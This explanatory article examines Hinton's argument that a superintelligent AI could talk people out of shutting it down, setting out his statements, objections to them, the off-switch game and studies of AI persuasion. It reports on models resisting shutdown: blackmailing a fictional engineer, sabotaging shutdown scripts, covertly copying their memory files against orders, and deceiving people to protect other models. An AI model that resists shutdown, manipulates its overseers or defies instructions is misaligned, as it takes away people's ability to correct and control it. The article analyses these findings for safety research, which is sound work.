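# Geoffrey Hinton's argument that a superintelligent AI could talk people out of switching it off

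## What Hinton argues and when he said it

Since May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that people could not count on switching off a superintelligent AI, because the AI would talk them out of it. Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, did much of the early work on neural networks, the computer models behind nearly all of today's AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's main prize, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

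Hinton left Google in May 2023 after ten years there. Fortune (2023) gave the usual explanation, that he wanted to speak more freely. Hinton himself gave several reasons that week: he was 75, he forgot things when he programmed, and he had recently stopped believing computer models were inferior to brains.

Hinton's argument answers a common objection: AI runs on computers that need electricity, and people control the electricity, so somebody can unplug an AI that becomes dangerous. Some legislators want to make sure this is possible. According to Ted Lieu's office, in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), the congressman and a Republican colleague introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026.

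Hinton's reply concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, including persuasion. He sees large language models as its forerunners. Developers train these models to predict text using a very large body of human writing, then train them further to be useful. An AI agent pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as answering questions. Agents adopt subgoals, which help them achieve the goal people gave them. Hinton likes to use a travel example to explain this. Anyone who wants to get from Britain to North America acquires the subgoal of getting to an airport.

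Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, honestly or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. Hinton uses the two words interchangeably, though an AI might talk someone out of a shutdown using only true statements. A switch-holder is anyone whose decision or cooperation a shutdown requires, from the executive who orders it to the technician who carries it out. Alignment, which Hinton regards as the real problem, is the work of making an AI system pursue what people actually want.

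### The EmTech talk, May 2023

Hinton had set out all the parts of his argument by 3 May 2023, when he spoke by video to EmTech Digital, a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the organiser's listing, MIT Technology Review's *The Future of Intelligence* (2023), he would give his views on the hype surrounding AI in a half-hour session, but he warned the audience about machines taking control.

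Hinton made the remark about manipulation in reply to a fairly light-hearted version of the unplugging objection. In Coconote's transcript, *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, the interviewer, Will Douglas Heaven, says that chatbots sometimes give him an uncanny feeling, and that when this happens he just closes his laptop. Hinton replies that these systems will have learned how to manipulate people from every novel ever written and everything Machiavelli wrote, and that people would not notice it happening. He compares them to a two-year-old who is offered peas or cauliflower and does not realise that he could refuse both. Hinton says an AI that could not pull levers itself could still "get us to pull levers", and that a good enough manipulator can invade a building in Washington without going there.

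That explained how an AI could stop people from switching it off, but not why it would try. Some minutes later, Heaven asked why a machine would have motivations of its own. Hinton called this a very good point. He said that evolution gave people goals they cannot easily turn off and that digital systems have none of these, but he worried that someone would give them the ability to create subgoals. An AI would then soon work out that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", since control helps with almost any other goal (quoted in Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

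The talk contains every part of the argument, first the means and later the motive, but Hinton did not combine them into a claim about an off switch. When Heaven joked about running into the street to unplug computers, the conversation turned to why nobody would stop developing AI. Hinton's reason was competition. He said that China would not stop if the United States did, and that Google could not hold back once Microsoft had gone ahead. This argument is about why people would choose to keep building AI, and it doesn't involve an AI persuading them. The two arguments are easy to confuse because the machines stay on in both cases.

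### Later statements, 2023 to 2026

In a CNN interview the same month, Hinton added that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The News International's *AI would learn to manipulate humans, warns Godfather of AI* also reports his prediction that an AI able to program would get around restrictions.

In October 2023, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Scott Pelley asked Hinton what he would say to someone who proposed just turning malevolent systems off. According to the transcript, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Hinton answered that they will be able to manipulate people, and again cited the novels and Machiavelli. He did not explicitly say that this manipulation would keep people from switching them off. Two days later, Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*,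 made that connection, reporting that in Hinton's view AI would have a way to stop people from switching it off. Hinton was more guarded about whether this would happen. Asked why AI systems would want to take over, he said "I'm not saying it will happen", and that it was unclear whether people could stop them from ever wanting to.

By the summer of 2025, Hinton's argument included survival as a second subgoal, alongside control. On 9 July he told the interviewer Nicholas Thompson that a model that wants to get something done knows it can't do so if it doesn't survive. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) transcribes the conversation.

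Hinton gave the fullest version of the argument two weeks later, on the podcast One Decision, in *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). Kate McCann asked whether people couldn't turn the AI off at the wall. Hinton called this the obvious sensible question and said that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had suggested a big off button. He named two problems with the button. A more intelligent AI could talk to the people in charge of the button and convince them that pressing it would lead to terrible things. It might also interfere with the mechanism connecting the button to the machines, since by then it would be allocating work to data centres and people would not understand what it was doing.

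The second problem is a separate argument about hacking or sabotage, which doesn't depend on persuasion. Evidence that an AI can break into computers supports this argument but doesn't affect the one about persuasion.

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Hinton listed survival first among the things AI agents will want. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports him saying that people cannot simply turn agents off, because the agents can easily manipulate their users. In August, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he added a remedy. *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* (Egan) describes his proposal to build "maternal instincts" into AI, on the model of a mother whose baby controls her although she is far more intelligent.

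Jon Stewart again raised the idea of pulling the plug that October, and Hinton's answer combined points he had made separately since EmTech. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), he says that an AI much smarter than people will be much better than any person at persuasion, so it will persuade "the guy who's in charge of unplugging it" not to do so. He links this to the US Capitol more directly than he does anywhere else, saying that somebody who wants to invade it need not go there, only be good at persuasion.

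His statements in 2026 add less. In September he told CNN that a kill switch for AI will not work in the long run. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports this without giving a reason, so it is good evidence that he still holds the conclusion but poor evidence of his current reasoning. In an interview with the *Atlantic* later that month, he emphasized motives. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that an AI much smarter than people will often take control from them simply because "that's the way to get stuff done", without any ill will. In November, at the inaugural Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he spoke more about supervision than shutdown. He compared a person overseeing a superintelligence to a five-year-old overseeing "an extremely tough adult", according to Field (2026), in *'Sock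 puppets'*.

### The argument in steps

Hinton makes the argument aloud, a few sentences at a time and usually because an interviewer has asked. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. An AI with goals will have reason to avoid shutdown.
2. A superintelligence will out-persuade people.
3. Persuading people is enough to get things done in the world.
4. So switch-holders will not use the switch when it matters.

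Hinton states each of these steps somewhere, but he leaves out the assumptions, some of them large, that are needed to get from one to the next.

On step 1, Hinton spoke of control in 2023, and by July 2025 he was saying outright that agents will want to survive. But an AI with a reason to avoid shutdown would not necessarily resist it, because training could also have given it a stronger reason to let people stop it. The step therefore holds only if nothing outweighs the survival subgoal. Hinton does not think it hopeless to give AI a motive that would, since he proposes maternal instincts.

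Hinton repeats Step 2 most often, and it is nearly true by definition if superintelligence is defined as above. It is less clear how large the AI's advantage would be. An AI could be more persuasive than any human who ever lived and still fail to sway someone at the switch who has already decided to ignore whatever it says. Hinton uses comparisons with small children to suggest that the gap would be enormous, but they only illustrate that belief and aren't evidence for it.

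Hinton states step 3 through the examples of the levers and the building in Washington. In both, people act on someone else's behalf. An AI might need less than that to avoid a shutdown, since it would be enough for the people who could switch it off to do nothing.

Hinton leaves the most unstated in step 4. He talks about one man in charge of unplugging, or a few people around one button. He assumes that the AI can communicate with them, does so before they act, and persuades enough of them. How many is enough depends on how many people must agree to cut the power, which Hinton does not specify. If any one of five people can cut it alone, the AI has to persuade all five, but if all five must agree, it has to persuade only one.

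### Two conclusions of different strength

Hinton's argument might support either of two conclusions. The weaker one is that an off switch is not a sufficient safeguard, so being able to unplug a superintelligence is no reason to stop worrying about it. This requires persuasion to work often enough to make relying on the switch reckless, which need not be very often when everyone could die. The stronger conclusion is that the switch is useless, which requires persuasion to work practically every time, on whoever holds the switch.

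Most of what Hinton says supports the weak conclusion. He told McCann that there are several problems with a big red button, which is a much weaker claim than saying she shouldn't install one. His phrase "in the long run" allows that a kill switch may work for a while. Some of his remarks suggest a stronger conclusion. He told Stewart without qualification that the AI would persuade the man at the plug. In Shanghai he compared AI to a pet tiger, which the owner must either train or get rid of, and added that "for AI, we have no way to eliminate it". But that last remark may not be about switches. It fits at least as well with what he had said on the podcast two days earlier, that nobody will stop AI development because it has so many good uses.

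Hinton told One Decision that a superintelligent AI will have the ability to wipe people out, and so "it mustn't want to". His advice to research how to make AI benevolent requires only the weak conclusion that the off switch is unreliable.

Nearly all of Hinton's argument is conditional on AI being much smarter than people, so shutting down a present-day model without trouble does not refute it. At EmTech he said "if they're much smarter than us", and on One Decision "once AI is more intelligent than us". He claimed only that the systems of July 2025 were roughly as persuasive as a person. In August 2025 he thought it a reasonable bet that AI smarter than people would arrive in five to 20 years, and by November 2026 he was saying that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed.

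The number that reporters usually attach to Hinton's warnings is his guess at the chance of human extinction, and it doesn't measure the strength of this argument. Jin and Qian note that in December 2024 he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction within three decades. When Thompson put a similar figure to him, 20 percent in 20 years, Hinton more or less accepted it but immediately said that such numbers are "all just gut feelings" and that there is no really good way to estimate any of them. He has given no figure for the chance that an AI would persuade the person who could switch it off not to do so.

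## Why an AI would resist being switched off

Hinton's first premise is that an AI with a goal and some ability to plan would have a motive to resist being switched off, even if it had no fear of death and no ill will.

Most subgoals help with a particular job, as getting to the airport helps with a trip to North America. But survival helps with nearly every job, and so does control over what the job depends on, such as money, computers or people. A person about to switch an AI agent off threatens both subgoals, so an agent that plans well enough will have a reason to stop that person, even though nobody programmed it to value its own existence.

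In his *Atlantic* interview of September 2026, Hinton imagined an AI told to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In Ma's account of the interview, a moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide for a better world to live in, and that getting rid of them is probably not what they meant. Hinton allowed that more intelligence might make people safer if the AI's main concern were their well-being. At present, he said, AIs' main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". Both agents would have a reason to stay on, because neither could reduce carbon dioxide after being switched off.

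Others described both subgoals before Hinton. In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro identified self-preservation as a subgoal of most goals. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the usual name, instrumental convergence, for the general claim that many different goals lead to the same subgoals.

Another philosopher, Thorstad (2026), argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the claim proves less than people think. Survival may help with many goals, but an AI can have several goals at once, including respect for what people prefer, and some of these may count against staying on. The case for fearing extinction also depends on the AI resisting shutdown when continuing to run would lead to catastrophe, and a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals people are likely to give it. For example, an AI told to raise a retailer's profits would fail if there were no shoppers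 left. Hinton's carbon dioxide agent is an exception, since it could still achieve its goal after the catastrophe.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, rejects the premise that an AI would resist being switched off. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people expect AI to seek power because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, evolution gave humans both, but AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve.

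Hinton accepts that much, as he told the EmTech audience. LeCun made a better argument in the public exchange that followed the article, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had argued that a robot would have survival as a subgoal because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun answered that this would matter only if people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He said competent designers would write safeguards into the objective and keep a way of adding more when the machine did something unforeseen. He compared doing otherwise to building cars without brakes. He also thought subgoals influence behaviour much less than built-in objectives do, and only temporarily, since the robot has no more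 reason to stay on once the coffee has arrived. In a later tweet, which Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* quotes, he said that AI assistants will simply have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

Hinton answers that control is useful whether or not anybody enjoys having it. He told *Quanta*, in *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. This addresses the point about instincts but not the one about safeguards. The maternal instincts Hinton proposes for AI would be much like the built-in drives LeCun recommends, so the two men mostly disagree about how reliably anyone could install them.

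In a 2019 exchange with Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun pointed out that Facebook, where he then worked, had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. LeCun took this to show that people can correct a machine's objective, while Russell took it to show that competent people give machines the wrong one. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, suggested that LeCun would accept a 99.9 percent chance of getting the objective right and Russell would not.

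If Hinton is right about persuasion, LeCun's correction mechanism has a further weakness. A person has to decide to edit the AI's objective, and an AI that could talk someone out of switching it off could presumably talk them out of that too.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), Russell and three colleagues had already studied what built-in drive would make an AI leave its off switch alone. They proposed making the AI uncertain about what people want. In their model, a robot is trying to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind and can act at once, without giving the person a chance to object. It can also switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for them to either approve or switch it off.

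Say the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| The AI's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

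Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is worth 4 more than acting at once, because the person's veto removes a 0.4 chance of losing 10. Mistakes reduce that gain. At an error rate of *e* = 0.4, deferring and acting at once are both worth 2, and at higher error rates the AI does better to bypass the person.

When a good action would gain as much as a bad one would lose, as here, the threshold equals the AI's own chance of being wrong, so the AI benefits from deferring only if the person errs less often than it would alone. If the AI were 95 percent sure that the action was good, it would have reason to defer only to someone who erred less than 5 percent of the time. An AI certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring, because a veto could only stop an action it already knows to be right. If it knows the action is worth +10, acting at once yields 10, while deferring yields 10(1 −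 *e*), which is at best a tie.

This makes the idea harder to apply to a superintelligence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not show the toddler a big red off switch. Hinton compares people to small children, which suggests that a superintelligence might see adults the same way. But people know things about their own wishes that an AI may not, and as long as that remains true, their ability to switch it off has some value.

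In the game, the AI also has a reason not to manipulate the person holding the switch. If it talked them into approving everything, their approval would give it no information, and the value of deferring to them would drop back to 2.

But the result depends mostly on how the problem is set up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the AI already aims at the person's good, that the person chooses more or less rationally, that there is only one decision to make, and that the person's response is the AI's only source of information. They concede that an AI with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide. An AI kept less sure than the evidence warrants also does less useful work. Later papers relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of belief and human error,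 and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfect human, some uncertainty is necessary for the AI to leave the switch alone. None of these papers explains how to train an AI to aim at the person's good.

### The blackmail experiments

The best-known evidence that existing models will act against a shutdown comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to internal email at a fictional company. The model could learn from the emails that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1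 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a deliberately extreme version, most models took an action that would have left an executive to die.

Blackmail is a crude way to persuade someone not to switch an AI off, so this scenario is closer to Hinton's than most AI tests are. But the engineer was fictional, so the result is evidence only about whether a model would try blackmail, not whether it would succeed.

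Critics called the scenario contrived, and to a large extent it was. The researchers wrote that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, explains that when a model found a harmless way out, the team changed the scenario to remove it. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said it was easy to steer a model into behaviour that would make headlines. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, made a more careful criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on anecdotes and unknowingly cued the animals. They asked for control conditions and a clear distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do.

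Lynch replied that nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, and that a model could always accept being replaced. He had wanted the demonstration to be as shocking as possible, to educate people about the risk. That is a fair defence of the demonstration, but 96 percent is still not an estimate of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

Anthropic's later work also raises doubt about why the models did it. In 2025 its researchers wrote that the models had "calculated it as the optimal path", which is more or less Hinton's premise. But Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with no practice in using tools as an agent. They think that in the test the model fell back on what it had absorbed from human writing, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story,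 and played the kind of AI that science fiction often depicts. It misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had some name other than Claude. A model playing a part is not reasoning from a goal to a subgoal, though the result for the engineer may be the same.

Training changed the behaviour considerably, which supports LeCun's position. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. However, Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios resembling the test can lower the score on that test without fixing the broader misbehaviour. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but the model still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer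 2026* (2026) that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

For their own experiments, Lynch and colleagues used an AI auditor to simulate workplaces, with 20 runs per model, and a second AI to classify what happened. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on an AI model and interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. The other 11 models intervened covertly once in 220 runs. The researchers had deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so they caution against ranking models by these rates. Most of the interference came from ethical objections rather than a concern for survival. In a scenario that did involve shutdown, based on a real agent's attempt to coerce a software maintainer, Gemini had instructions to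 comply gracefully. It backed up its memory files anyway, and when the operator told it to remove the copy, it secretly made another. The behavior in this single transcript is what one would expect if Hinton's premise were right.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down, and told them to allow the shutdown. According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, its o3 in 7 and its o4-mini in 1. Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied every time.

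Palisade later tested 13 models. By Thorstad's account, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs when they had no instruction to comply. With such an instruction, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2 percent. Thorstad reads most of this as evidence against widespread resistance, which is reasonable for the present models. The weaker version of Hinton's conclusion, that an off switch is not a sufficient safeguard, requires much less resistance to be true, and a 2 percent failure rate would be high if the switch were the only safeguard.

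Thorstad also finds the original resistance unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and shutdown would interrupt it. But that is a small-scale case of Hinton's premise. Researchers at Google DeepMind found a better reason for doubt when they reworked the instructions for three leading models. The models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to carry out the shutdown. They also stopped when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have provoked resistance from anything with a survival instinct. The models may have been unsure which instruction took priority. An agent that cared only about the task might also not mind handing it to a more capable one.

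Palisade Research's February 2026 follow-up, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, is close to a small-scale test of Eric Schmidt's big off button. A language model controlled a robot dog with orders to patrol a room, where the researchers had put a red button that would shut the dog down. After seeing a person press the button, the model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicitly instructing the model to allow shutdown made this rarer in simulation but did not end it. The model tampered with software and did not persuade anyone, so the test supports only Hinton's claim that an AI would have a motive to resist being switched off, not his claim that it could talk people out of it.

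Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven AI models a task that would lead to the shutdown of another model. All seven acted to protect the other model, and the researchers say their methods included deception and disabling shutdowns. This result fits Hinton's premise badly. An AI's own survival helps it finish a task, but protecting the other model did not help with this task and meant defying the instructions.

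## Whether AI could out-persuade people

Hinton gives two reasons for his second premise, that a superintelligence would be far better than people at persuasion. The first is that models learn persuasion from human writing. Novels and online arguments are full of people flattering, threatening and lying to one another, and a model has to learn how they do it to predict the next word well. TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* quotes Hinton saying that AI "has learned by example how to do it".

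Hinton's second reason is the gap in intelligence between a superintelligent AI and people. Learning from human writing could make an AI as good as a very well-read manipulator, but Hinton needs the gap to explain why no human could match it. He compares it to the gap between adults and small children.

### The three-year-old

In his EmTech talk, Hinton compared people to a two-year-old dealing with an adult. In Shanghai in July 2025 he made the child three, and Jin and Qian quote him as saying that "manipulating a three-year-old is very easy". Shibu (2025), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*, describes him predicting at Ai4 the following month that AI could control people as easily as an adult gets a three-year-old to do something by promising candy. His November 2026 comparison, with a five-year-old, is the closest to the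 shutdown scenario because the child is supposed to be in charge of the adult. Field quotes Hinton adding that the real difference in intelligence "could be much greater".

Three-year-olds are a poor comparison for the people who would control an AI's off switch. A three-year-old has little experience of being tricked, no institutions to rely on and no warning that the adult might be deceiving them. An engineer responsible for shutting down a dangerous AI would have all three. She could distrust whatever it told her, ask her colleagues, or refuse to talk to it. The adult in Hinton's example also owns the candy, and can pick the child up if the offer fails. Intelligence alone often isn't enough to persuade a three-year-old. An AI that couldn't act physically would need something to offer, though it could presumably promise better things than candy, such as a cure for the engineer's sick father.

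The best reply on Hinton's behalf is that people have to judge their defences with the same minds the AI would be outwitting. A three-year-old may know not to go off with strangers and think this keeps her safe, until a stranger says her mother sent him. Adults' rules may also have holes they can't see. This possibility is hard to rule out and just as hard to test, because nobody can list the tricks people would fail to foresee. The reply is weaker against an engineer who simply refuses to listen, because refusing works whether or not she understands the trick. It also assumes that people become easier to persuade, without limit, as the persuader gets cleverer.

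### The Facebook page

Hinton also makes a claim about existing AI that is easier to check. According to TechRadar, he cited studies more than a year old in which AI was as good as a human at manipulating someone, and better "if they can both see the person's Facebook page".

He probably means the experiment in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In it, 900 people held ten-minute online debates, some against another person and some against OpenAI's GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts from a survey the participant had filled in: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. No opponent saw a participant's Facebook page. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81 percent higher against GPT-4 with the six facts than against a human without them. When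 GPT-4 also lacked the facts, the odds were 22 percent higher than against a human, a difference that could easily have been chance. Having the facts did not make human opponents detectably more persuasive.

That is roughly the pattern Hinton describes, but it does not show that the personal information made the difference. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* an error in the direct comparison between GPT-4 with the personal information and GPT-4 without it. The corrected difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07, originally 0.04). The study supports Hinton's claim that AI can match or beat ordinary people in a short debate, but it only weakly supports his explanation.

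### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A much larger study suggests that personal data adds very little to an AI's persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, their opinions moved by an average of 9.4 points. Giving the model information about the person added about 0.4 points, and no method of doing so added more than 1 point.

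Model size mattered more, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. If that rate held, another 16 points would take ten billion times as much computing power, so size alone looks like a slow way to gain the kind of advantage Hinton imagines. The training that developers do afterwards had larger effects. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies, which raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9.

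The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. Models given it were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's own experiences as political canvassers do, worked less well than just telling them to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

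Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but the newer version of GPT-4o dropped from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to use facts. The researchers estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The inaccuracy seems to have been mostly a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

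Lying does help an AI argue for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In their first experiment, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later experiment, telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the gain in belief to 4.6 points. But an AI facing shutdown may not need to lie. If it runs a hospital's systems, it can truthfully say that patients will suffer when it is switched off.

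The conspiracy experiments also tested the effect of a second opinion, a defence that a toddler lacks. After the AI had argued for a theory, people had a second conversation in which the AI's false claims were rebutted, and they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. So outside advice can undo the effect, at least when the adviser is honest and the person hears the advice before acting.

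None of this looks very Machiavellian. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) was a closer test, with experiments at Google DeepMind on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as turning someone against a policy. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and invented urgency. A control group read information cards that favoured one side.

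On public policy, the model used these tactics in 30 percent of its replies when instructed to and in 9 percent when not. Both versions swayed more people than the cards did. The more manipulative version did no better than the other on public policy, but it did do better on some measures in the finance and health experiments. So Hinton is right that models have learned how people manipulate each other, but so far these tactics contribute less to their success than how much they have to say.

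### AI against experts

Until recently, it was unclear whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies and found no overall difference between the two. Most of the people in such comparisons were ordinary volunteers, and the models were older.

The strongest evidence now comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and the best performers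 from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

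The coaching lasted about eight hours. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. Hinton told his interviewer that if you debated an AI about anything, "you'd lose", and he was right about short typed debates on policy.

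The AI's lead came from writing more and faster, which has little to do with Hinton's picture of an adult seeing through a child. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Someone guarding the switch could remove the AI's advantage by accepting only short messages. A superintelligence might still get far more out of 50 words than a champion debater does, and no present-day experiment can measure that.

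One finding does support Hinton's warning that people would not notice the manipulation. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied to them.

The effects on opinion faded over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments with 19 models, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. An AI might therefore have to persuade people repeatedly to avoid being switched off for years.

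### Acting against one's own interests

The best-known objection to Hinton's second premise rests on the point that people lose nothing by changing an opinion. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2025), treats AI as a technology akin to electricity rather than a separate species. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on their site, AI Snake Oil, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

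The closest test of persuasion is a quiz experiment with 1,242 people, described in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The study paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for steering them to an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers gave the assigned answer 67.5 percent of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and 59.9 percent of the time when a human did. When the assigned answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 percent. A control group that took the quiz alone got 70 percent of their answers right. People paired with Claude got only 55 percent right when Claude argued for a wrong answer, so they earned less.

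Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that these persuaders were not trained and that the sums were small. They could also say that the quiz takers never chose to act against their own interests, since they thought they were picking the right answer. But an AI facing shutdown would mislead people in the same way. Someone it has convinced that a shutdown would be a disaster will leave it on, thinking this is in everybody's interest, including her own. The objection applies best to someone who knows the AI is dangerous and has to be persuaded to leave it on anyway.

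The 2026 experiments measured people's actions rather than just their opinions, and one of them used professional human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues had participants talk with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then let them donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21. This is the comparison with trained persuaders that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, although donating up to £1 to a children's charity hardly goes against a person's interests. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of shopping, reports that the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22 to 61 percent across five conditions, compared with the 20 percent expected if they had picked at random.

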